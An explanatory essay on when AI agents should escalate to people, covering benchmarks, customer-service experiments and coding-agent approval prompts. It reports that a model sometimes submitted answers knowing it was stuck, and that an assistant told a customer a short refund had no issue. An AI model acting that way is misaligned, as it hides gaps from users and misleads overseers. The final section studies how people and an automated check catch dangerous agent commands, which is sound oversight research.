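Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, tested a simple rule in the video game Minecraft. The agent splits a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, into smaller steps. If a step takes too many moves, the agent counts it as a failure and tries to correct itself. If it fails more than a set number of times in a row, it asks a person for help. The limit was three in the main experiments, so the fourth consecutive failure triggered a request.

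The agent used a general language model that lacked some basic knowledge of Minecraft. For instance, it tried to mine stone with its bare hands and looked for wood in a desert. Ten people with experience of the game each helped it through 15 tasks. On the hard tasks, it succeeded 10% of the time alone and 82% with help, which took an average of 79 seconds of a person's time per task.

Those figures also depended on how the agent asked for help. It asked through a second model, which was trained to question the expert and turn the replies into a plan. When the experts instead received the agent's log of past actions and gave advice directly, the agent succeeded on 68% of the hard tasks, and each task took 310 seconds of the experts' time.

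The researchers then varied the limit. For the stone pickaxe, raising it from one failure to three cut the human share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%. Above three, success fell sharply because the agent got into situations it couldn't recover from. For a wooden sword, which takes fewer steps, the agent succeeded every time with limits of up to five. So the best limit depends on how much a failed attempt damages later ones.

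The rule works in Minecraft because the agent can detect when it has failed to get stone by checking its inventory. At the shop, a failure counter would stay at zero even after a wrong refund, because the refund goes through just as a correct one would.

### Do agents notice what they haven't been told?

A coding agent tends to produce something that runs even when it has guessed a missing requirement. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI, the labelling company, test for this problem in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026). HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half asking the agent to change a piece of software and half asking it to write a database query.

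Annotators started with tasks that strong models could already solve and planted three to five "blockers" in each. Some blockers are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick" pit stops that doesn't define "quick". Others are ambiguous phrases, such as "countries in the Middle East". The rest are contradictions, such as a query that asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. Each blocker has a single correct resolution that the agent can't find or reasonably guess. The team kept a task only if models almost always failed it without asking and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time once it had all the answers.

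Most blockers become apparent only after work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request.

The "human" who answers is another language model, Llama 3.3 70B. It compares each question with the list of planted blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise, the agent receives "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers two blockers resolves only one.

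The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of blockers resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks five questions about a task with four blockers. Three questions are relevant, but two of them target the same blocker, so the agent resolves only two blockers. Precision is 3/5 = 0.6, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and Ask-F1 is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The formula gives low scores to agents that ask about everything. An agent that resolves 80% of the blockers scores about 0.15 if only 8% of its questions are relevant.

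Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, but real users may not. The agent in the example would fail its task despite its middling score, because completing a task requires resolving every blocker.

The table gives the April 2026 results as the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, told everything | Database, had to ask | Software, told everything | Software, had to ask |
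|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

These drops look dramatic partly because missing one blocker makes the whole task fail. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, and the chances are independent, it resolves all four 14% of the time. Given three attempts, it would resolve all four in at least one of them about 36% of the time, close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

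The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models averaged between one and two questions per task, though the tasks had nearly four blockers on average. Gemini averaged 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third were relevant. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues treat this as a characteristic of the model, but their evidence is only eight of 20 failures of one type, on database tasks where Claude could have asked.

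In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Even without that final reward, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, so the scheme encourages a fair amount of asking. Training raised Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and the model solved more tasks. Training on one kind of task also improved its questions on the other, which suggests that it learned something fairly general about noticing gaps. However, each test used only 30 tasks.

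Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with about 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77%. The test conditions have probably changed since April, because Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38% overall, up from 24% in the original results. Still, the top score is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6 in the same ranking. The leading agents now do roughly as well when they have to ask for missing information as the April models did when they were given all of it.

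Real people are less helpful than ordinary simulated users. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026), 19 people answered agents' questions on planning tasks such as assigning nurses to shifts. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's. Zhou also tested four leading models with a simulated user adjusted to behave more like those people. The agents uncovered 39–52% of the facts that affected the best plan and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't, so they barely distinguished between the two. An agent that does well on HiL-Bench may therefore need several more questions to get the same information from a busy manager.

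### How readily different models ask

HiL-Bench tests whether an agent notices a gap. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied what a model does when it knows roughly how likely it is to be right. They asked eight models to predict real past decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each case came with a hint about the accuracy of a simple prediction rule, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

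For each model, they estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for a much larger Qwen model and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Two other models escalated so readily that their estimates were above 100%. Readiness to escalate did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

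None of these thresholds is wrong, because nobody had told the models what a mistake or a review would cost. But a developer who swaps one model for another could unintentionally change the supervisor's workload by a large amount. With the shop's costs, a model like GPT-5-mini would usually pay a refund that was only 60% likely to be right, risking $16 to save $6. GPT-5-nano would escalate about half of the refunds that were 90% likely to be right.

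The models also misjudged their own accuracy. To estimate what a model believed about itself, the researchers removed the hint and found the hinted accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. By this measure the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons, or 66%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated 80% against an actual 78%. Yet it underrated itself by as much as 38 points on some loan decisions and overrated itself by as much as 27 points when judging whether comments were toxic. A shop that adjusted the threshold by the average bias would have corrected neither. (The measure assumes that a model treats its own sense of accuracy the way it treats a written hint, which may not hold.)

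The researchers then tried to correct the models' behaviour in a case where a mistake is four times as bad as a review, so a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
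| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake and compare the result with the cost of asking. After training, the model made almost no errors, even on film recommendations, which were not in the training examples.

Without the hint, however, the fine-tuned model invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that number. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. Training had taught it the rule from the start of this section but not how to estimate p. A business would have to supply p from another source, such as its records of how often the assistant gets each kind of request right.

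### Asking only when help would change the answer

A low p isn't enough to justify a question. If the assistant is unsure whether a parcel will arrive on Friday and the reviewer sees the same tracking page, asking achieves nothing. The rule for a fallible reviewer already accounts for this, since it can be written as q − p > L/C. The assistant should ask when the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds its own by enough to make asking worthwhile.

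Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, built a system on this idea. It estimates the probability that help would substantially improve the agent's answer and asks for help when that estimate is above a threshold. The operator sets a target for missed support, the share of cases in which help would have made a difference but the agent didn't ask, and this target determines the threshold. They proved that this kind of threshold meets a given target with the fewest requests.

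If the agent doesn't ask for help, nobody learns whether help would have mattered. The system therefore also asks in a small random share of the cases below the threshold, much as the shop would check a random sample of unflagged refunds. If one of these random requests for help proves useful, the system lowers the threshold considerably. If a request for help above the threshold proves useful, the system raises the threshold slightly. It also learns from the results which kinds of cases benefit from help.

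The team tested this with three models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household robot plans and hard maths problems. They let each model decide for itself when to ask, then set the system to miss useful help at the same rate. When the system learned from the text of the requests, it asked for help less often than the model did on its own in all 12 combinations of model and task. Using only the model's confidence sometimes led to fewer requests for help than the model's own decisions and sometimes to many more.

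The help in these tests came from data sets, database queries and a stronger model, all of which are more consistent than a person. The system also needs feedback after each request on whether the help improved the answer. That's easy to check for a maths problem, but the shop would need someone to judge it.

### Many agents and one person

So far L has been fixed. But one person may supervise several agents, and while that person answers one question, the other questions have to wait. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled this in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* with agents that each lack one fact, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept. In each period an agent can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question to the person, who is only sometimes available.

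They started with a single agent that has no other work left. Its best policy uses two thresholds, both of them numbers of failed searches. One tells the agent when to send its question. The other tells it when to stop searching while it waits for a reply. A further search during the wait is worthwhile if:

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period / chance that the person is available) > cost of a search

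In one of their examples, the penalty is 1 for an answer, 1 for each period of delay and 0.1 for a search. The person is available half the time, so the bracket comes to 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. The fact has a 60% chance of being in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success, but every failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the fact. After four failures, the next search has a 4.3% chance of success and an expected benefit of 0.13, which is more than the 0.1 penalty, so it is worth making. After five, the expected benefit is only 0.07 and the agent should wait for the person.

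When an agent should ask for help depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. If the penalty is 8, the agent should search until it has failed three times, then ask.

With several agents, no such rule can be applied to each one separately, because the right order of questions depends on who else is waiting. In another example the person is always available, a single search settles whether the records contain the fact, and three tasks differ in urgency:

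| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance the fact is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, because A is much more urgent. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. A will probably find its answer in the records, which leaves the person free to answer C in the next period. Answering A first would probably keep both B and C waiting.

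The agents in this model never act on a guess, but the same reasoning applies to the shop. Suppose a question to the supervisor also delays other agents' questions, at a cost of $4. This raises the total cost of asking to $10 and lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. An assistant that is 80% likely to be right should then go ahead when other agents are waiting, though it should still ask when the supervisor is free.

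An agent that still has other work to do may be right to ask for help early, even if it ends up asking more questions, because the person can answer while it works. In one of the examples, the best policy had a 50% chance of requiring an answer from the person, and this rose to 75% when the agent had one other piece of work to do.

For several agents, the researchers designed a policy that estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its costs were 18–31% lower on average than those of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking. Most of that gain came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking on each task. A policy that did this but ignored delays between tasks had costs only about 1% higher. The difference grew to 12% with 48 tasks, so coordination matters mainly to people who supervise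 many agents.

They also had agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol make purchasing decisions, four at a time, with a scripted person answering. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, taking the queue into account saved 11% on average. The savings varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, and in the other three conditions they were between zero and 2.5%.

The model also assumes that the person answers one question per period and is always right. Many people instead check in occasionally and answer several questions in one sitting, so agents would do better to have their questions ready when the person checks in.

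## What happens when a person takes over a failing conversation?

The rules for when to ask for help assume that a person's review always takes the same effort and has the same chance of success. In a live conversation, both depend on how long the assistant has been failing before a person steps in. A customer who has explained a problem four times is harder to satisfy than one who has explained it once, even if the solution is the same.

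The best evidence on this comes from a randomised experiment that the Chinese company Alibaba ran for 17 days in August 2024 on Taobao, its main online marketplace. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the experiment in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

### How the experiment worked

Taobao had about 38,000 customer-service workers, who worked remotely and earned a fee for each chat. A simple rule-based chatbot answered customers first, and a worker handled whatever it couldn't solve. In 2024 Alibaba added an AI agent that could hold the conversation itself. It inferred the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions and applied the company's standard procedure.

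Alibaba classed a chat as suitable for the agent if the problem was standardised enough for such a procedure to resolve. Only 5.8% of chats in the data qualified, and more than half of those that went to the agent were about payments. Workers handled all the other chats from start to finish.

Every chat that the agent handled also had a worker responsible for it, who could watch it on a separate screen while serving other customers. The agent carried on whether or not the worker was looking, so the worker was really on the loop, although Wang and colleagues call the arrangement human-in-the-loop. A takeover could start in three ways:

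- A monitoring program detected a request beyond the agent's abilities, for example because the customer had changed the subject.
- Another program detected frustration or doubt in the customer's wording.
- The worker decided to step in without an alert.

In each case the worker then finished the chat.

Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 workers to supervise the agent, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The researchers compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before the experiment, using data on 680,676 chats from the whole month. They measured how long each chat lasted, how the customer rated it from 1 to 5, and whether the customer contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days. The average chat lasted nearly eight minutes. Customers made a repeat contact after 43% of chats and rated only 17%.

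### Faster chats and lower ratings

| Effect of introducing the agent | Chats suitable for AI | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −15% | −2% | −3% |
| Customer rating | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Repeat contacts, in percentage points | +2.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |

(Wang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of duration and read the results directly as percentages, which overstates large falls. The durations here are converted, so their 16.8% becomes 15%.)

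They conclude that the agent made little difference to whether customers' problems were ultimately solved. That seems too confident for the chats suitable for AI, where the margin of error includes anything from a slight fall in repeat contacts to a rise of about five points. When they grouped the data by hour instead of by day, repeat contacts rose by 2.5 points, which was statistically significant.

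The improvement in the other chats is more surprising, since the agent took no part in them. Workers who supervised it had as many chats open as before, but switched away from their own customers slightly less often and spent six fewer seconds away per chat. Wang and colleagues think the agent freed some of the workers' attention. Pay may have influenced where that attention went, because Alibaba paid a quality bonus on the chats workers handled from start to finish but apparently paid for the chats suitable for AI by volume alone.

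The overall rating held up because the agent handled so few chats. If half of all chats had been suitable for AI and the effect on each type had stayed the same, the average rating would have fallen by about 0.16 points.

### Technical failures and frustrated customers

Workers took over about 65% of the chats that the agent began. To see how these turned out, the researchers paired 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the other group had handled alone. They matched the chats on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message.

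| What ended the agent's part | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a technical problem | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Program detected frustration | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in without an alert | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nothing, as the agent finished the chat | 35% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

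When a worker took over after a technical failure, the chat took longer but its quality didn't suffer. The customer had typically asked for something the agent couldn't do, and the worker could do it. When a worker took over after a frustration alert, chats took 50% longer, and customers were still less satisfied and more likely to come back.

The chats that nobody took over also got poor ratings, and they account for about two-thirds of the total loss in ratings when each row is weighted by its share of chats. These customers didn't come back more often, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked how the agent communicated rather than what it did. If so, better takeovers would have recovered only about a third of the lost satisfaction.

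Comparisons between the rows are weaker evidence than the main experiment because the matching used only information from the start of each chat. Some customers would have become angry with a human worker too, but their matches include many people who stayed calm. This makes the takeovers after frustration look worse than they were. The chats that the agent finished probably have the opposite bias, since neither the programs nor the worker had found a reason to intervene. Their low ratings are more striking as a result.

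### Did the workers stop trying?

To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues examined what workers did after taking over. They counted messages and had a language model score the content of each transcript. Its scores agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 500 chats.

| After the takeover | Technical problem | Frustration | Worker's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the worker sent | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
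| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 s | 21.0 s | 18.7 s |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |

Workers who took over from the agent after a frustration alert also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, though they showed about as much empathy. The researchers attribute this to learned helplessness, or giving up when effort seems pointless. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to reverse a bad experience.

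The drop in initiative is fairly large, but the other evidence for reduced effort is weaker. Workers sent only a tenth fewer messages after a frustration alert than after a technical one, and the one-second difference in delay is within the margin of error. They also joined frustrated customers' conversations at a later point, so their share of the exchanges would have been smaller even with full effort. Judging from the averages, the agent had already held roughly seven exchanges with a frustrated customer, compared with three before a technical takeover, so there may also have been fewer questions left to ask.

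Timing therefore seems to matter at least as much as effort. The frustration program usually raised an alert late in the chat, when customers' messages had already become quite negative. Technical alerts and workers' own interventions came much earlier. But ratings fell by half a point when workers stepped in early on their own initiative, perhaps because they picked conversations that were already going badly. To separate the effect of timing from that of workers' choice of chats, Alibaba would have to make the frustration program more sensitive in a random selection of conversations. That would also send more false alarms to workers who already had about three chats open at once.

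The company could also have some workers only supervise the agent, so that they notice trouble sooner. Lu worries about the morale of workers who would face angry customers all day, and recommends giving them extra training, incentives and recognition. The company would probably also lose the improvement in its other chats, which came from workers who did both jobs.

### What a 2024 system can tell us about current ones

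The experiment is a poor guide to how often a current agent needs a person to take over. Language models have improved a lot since August 2024, and an agent built on one today could take on far more than 6% of Taobao's requests and misunderstand fewer of them. The cases that still reach staff may be harder on average, or may involve decisions the company doesn't let its agent make.

The lower ratings for chats that the agent finished may not have lasted either. They depended on how the agent wrote and what customers thought of AI at the time, and both have probably changed. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, so no workers were left without it for comparison.

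The findings about people are more likely to hold as models improve, because a better model doesn't make a customer it has already angered easier to win back, or let a worker read three conversations at once. But the evidence comes from remote workers at one company over 17 days, and businesses that pay differently or have more experienced staff might do better.

### When the AI drafts and a person decides

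Alibaba had already tested a more cautious arrangement. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 fairly new service workers and about 2.56 million chats over four weeks in January and February 2024. For a randomly chosen half of the workers, an AI assistant drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. The worker could send the draft with one click, edit it or ignore it, and the customer saw only what the worker sent.

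Workers used the drafts in 21.5% of their chats. Access to the drafts shortened the average chat by about six seconds and raised ratings by 0.04 points, but didn't change repeat contacts within three days. By contrast, ratings fell by 0.41 points when the later agent spoke to customers directly. When a worker rejects a bad draft, the customer never sees it, so there is no frustration to repair. However, the experiments covered different workers and requests, so the gap in ratings doesn't isolate the effect of letting the AI speak to customers directly.

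In both experiments, AI made chats faster without clearly reducing repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's procedures limited what workers could offer. The AI didn't change those procedures, so even with faster or politer replies, workers couldn't give a refund that the rules didn't allow.

The drafts helped some workers much more than others. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of workers with the lowest earlier ratings. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points and slightly increased repeat contacts. Using the drafts led these top workers to spend more time in other chats and reply more slowly, which seems to have disrupted the continuity of their conversations. However, with no significant effect in the second-best group, the five groups' effects average about 0.16 points, roughly four times the overall figure. Part of the pattern could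 therefore be workers' ratings returning towards normal after an unusually good or bad month.

### What the person needs to know

A takeover goes better if the person already knows what has happened. In a cold transfer, the person taking over gets little or no background, and the customer has to start again. When the imaginary shop's assistant passes on the claim for the ruined rug, the staff member needs four things.

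| What to pass on | In the rug case | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's aim | payment for the rug | the staff member reopens the question of the fee |
| The history | the order, the leak and the messages so far | the customer describes the leak again |
| The steps tried | full $180 refund paid, no photograph requested yet | the shop refunds the machine twice |
| The reason for escalation | the assistant has no tool for damage claims | the staff member sends the customer back to the assistant |

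YCloud's *WhatsApp AI Customer Service and Human Handoff*, a page from a company that sells such systems, recommends a similar summary, covering the customer's aim, the information collected, the actions attempted and the open question. Alibaba's workers could see a customer's contact details, orders and earlier contacts beside the chat. These details are useful, but they don't show what an assistant has just tried or why it stopped.

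A worker who takes over a chat needs more than the assistant's summary, because the assistant may repeat its own mistake in it. In one chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The assistant replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker took over, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest. If the assistant had summarised that chat as "refund checked, no problem found", a hurried worker might have believed it. The worker should also be able to see the customer's messages and the payment record.

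Recording the reason for a takeover helps the company learn from it. Alibaba's data didn't record whether workers had stepped in because of a technical problem or a customer's mood, so the researchers couldn't tell which early takeovers had helped most.

Neither Alibaba experiment compared cold transfers with well-prepared ones, so the time lost to cold transfers has to be estimated. Even when Taobao's workers could watch the agent's chat, technical takeovers made the chat 21% longer, which is about a minute and a half for an average chat. A cold transfer adds the time it takes to collect the facts again. If this takes two minutes and the shop's assistant transfers 300 conversations a month, staff lose ten hours a month to questions that customers have already answered. Customers lose the same ten hours, and the repetition may cause the frustration that workers then find hard to repair.

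Customers also have to realise that a person has arrived. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 service workers and more than 250,000 conversations. AI suggestions helped the workers reply 22% faster, and customers' mood generally improved. But when a chatbot had already failed, very quick replies made customers suspect that they were still talking to it, and slower replies improved their mood. The worker could give a name and mention a detail of the problem, which would show that a person is there and has read the conversation. This seems less wasteful than adding an artificial delay.

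### Conversations that never reach staff

Companies often judge a service assistant by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching staff. They would learn more from its resolution rate, the share of customers whose problem is solved. The two can move in opposite directions, because a customer who gives up counts as contained.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact the shop each month, and it then hides the button for reaching a person behind several extra questions.

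| | Button easy to find | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant solved the problem | 640 | 650 |
| Customer gave up | 160 | 250 |
| Reached staff, who solved it | 180 | 90 |
| Reached staff, who didn't | 20 | 10 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 90% |
| Resolution rate | 82% | 74% |

The shop's containment rate rises by ten points and its staff have half as much work, but 80 fewer customers get what they need. Of the customers who would have asked for a person, ten now persist and get an answer from the assistant, while 90 leave with nothing.

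A company can find some of these failures by counting repeat contacts, as the referral programme's team did. But the count misses people who give up for good, and any who phone or complain somewhere that the company doesn't connect with the original chat. To find them, the company has to take a sample of customers whose conversations ended without staff and ask whether their problem was solved.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot would answer calls and resolve standard questions. Staff and their union then noticed that the number of contacts was rising, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ-бумеранг* (2026). In August the bank admitted that its assessment hadn't considered everything and offered the workers a choice between staying and voluntary redundancy. The rise showed that the bank couldn't yet manage without those workers,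 though it doesn't prove that the bot was leaving customers without help.

### Klarna's partial return to staff

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. This was two-thirds of its customer service chats, and Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. According to the announcement, published in FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month*, customers were as satisfied as with human staff, finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and made 25% fewer repeat enquiries.

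The fall in repeat enquiries suggests that the assistant wasn't simply turning people away. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and an assistant that takes the easier questions will look faster than the people who used to answer everything. CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service; It's Getting Smarter About It* adds that Klarna seems to have had few self-service tools beforehand, so simpler software might have achieved some of the same gains.

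Klarna froze hiring for more than a year, and its workforce shrank by 22%, Vedomosti reports. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing on costs had lowered service quality and that Klarna would now make sure customers could always reach a person. The company started a trial in which service staff worked remotely and logged in when needed, much like Uber drivers.

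This was a smaller change than many headlines implied. The trial had only two workers at the time, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки, але тепер знову наймає людей*. Klarna still used a few thousand outsourced staff and hoped the scheme would eventually replace them, PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported. Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that the headlines were wrong. The assistant still handled two-thirds of chats and was taking on more kinds of question, while Klarna hired people for difficult conversations that it had previously outsourced.

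By November 2025, Klarna was crediting its assistant with doing the work of 853 full-time staff and saving about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). In February 2026, Klarna's chief executive, Siemiatkowski, described a two-tier service, with AI for basic questions and people for a "VIP" experience. CX Foundation (2026) reported that Klarna was recruiting some of its keenest customers to work part-time, and he said their satisfaction scores were "through the roof". Customer Experience Dive noted that Klarna still planned to reduce headcount and outsourcing in the long term.

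The arrangement was much the same in November 2026, when IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire Staff Quickly* described AI handling routine enquiries and people handling complicated ones. Klarna was still expanding its use of AI, and on 17 November it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that handles shopping, returns and bookings (*From returns to restaurant bookings*).

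### How much customers value access to a person

Klarna's promise that customers can always reach a person matches what most customers say they want. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. Half said that generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, but 87% said it was essential that companies using it also offer a human option. Customers who were unwilling to use AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds.

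Survey respondents can call an option essential without giving anything up, so the 87% figure doesn't predict how many would use it. But the answer from unwilling customers gives companies a commercial reason to offer it, whatever the law requires. Gartner analyst Eric Keller advises against making AI a compulsory first step for every problem, because customers who sit through several failed attempts are less likely to use it again. A visible option to reach a person may therefore lead customers to use the assistant more, including for some problems it can solve by itself.

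## Does asking people to approve each action catch dangerous ones?

The imaginary shop's supervisor approves a handful of refunds a day. A programmer working with a coding agent may have to answer dozens or even hundreds of approval prompts a day, each for running a command or changing a file. The prompts protect the programmer's work only if the programmer refuses the dangerous actions.

### How the prompts work

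A coding agent changes software by editing files and running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A command might run a test, install a package or delete a database. When the language model proposes a command, the program around the model checks the user's settings and either runs the command or holds it and shows the user an approval prompt.

*Choose a permission mode* lists the permission settings for Claude Code, a widely used coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In Manual mode, the agent can read the project's files freely but needs permission for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A looser mode also lets it edit files without asking. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The loosest mode skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. New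 sessions generally started in Manual mode until August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default.

How much an approval prompt shows depends on the product and the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code displays the exact changes before editing a file, Devin presents a whole plan for approval, and Gemini CLI explains why a command may be risky. But most prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line.

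### What users do with them

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99 of every 100 requests are safe, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of them. The automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, which can't get bored, also approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

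Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than single commands, and they probably do. However, a user can reject a safe plan because they want a different design, and there is much less to dislike about a command that runs the tests. The rejection rate therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

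Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were very broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many people intend to concentrate on the dangerous cases.

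Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users both hear of more problems and see more prompts, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

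### One dangerous prompt among many safe ones

To test whether people notice dangerous permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

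The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's check blocked 937 (89.0%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

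If every command had needed approval from both the check and the person, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053. Adding the person to the check would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

That is less than you would expect from the separate percentages. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed, and the two together would have caught 90.5%. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too.

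The extra safety would also take a lot of work. The testers caught one more dangerous command than the check alone would for every 176 dangerous ones they saw. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, users would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop that one additional command. At five seconds per prompt, that is roughly 240 hours.

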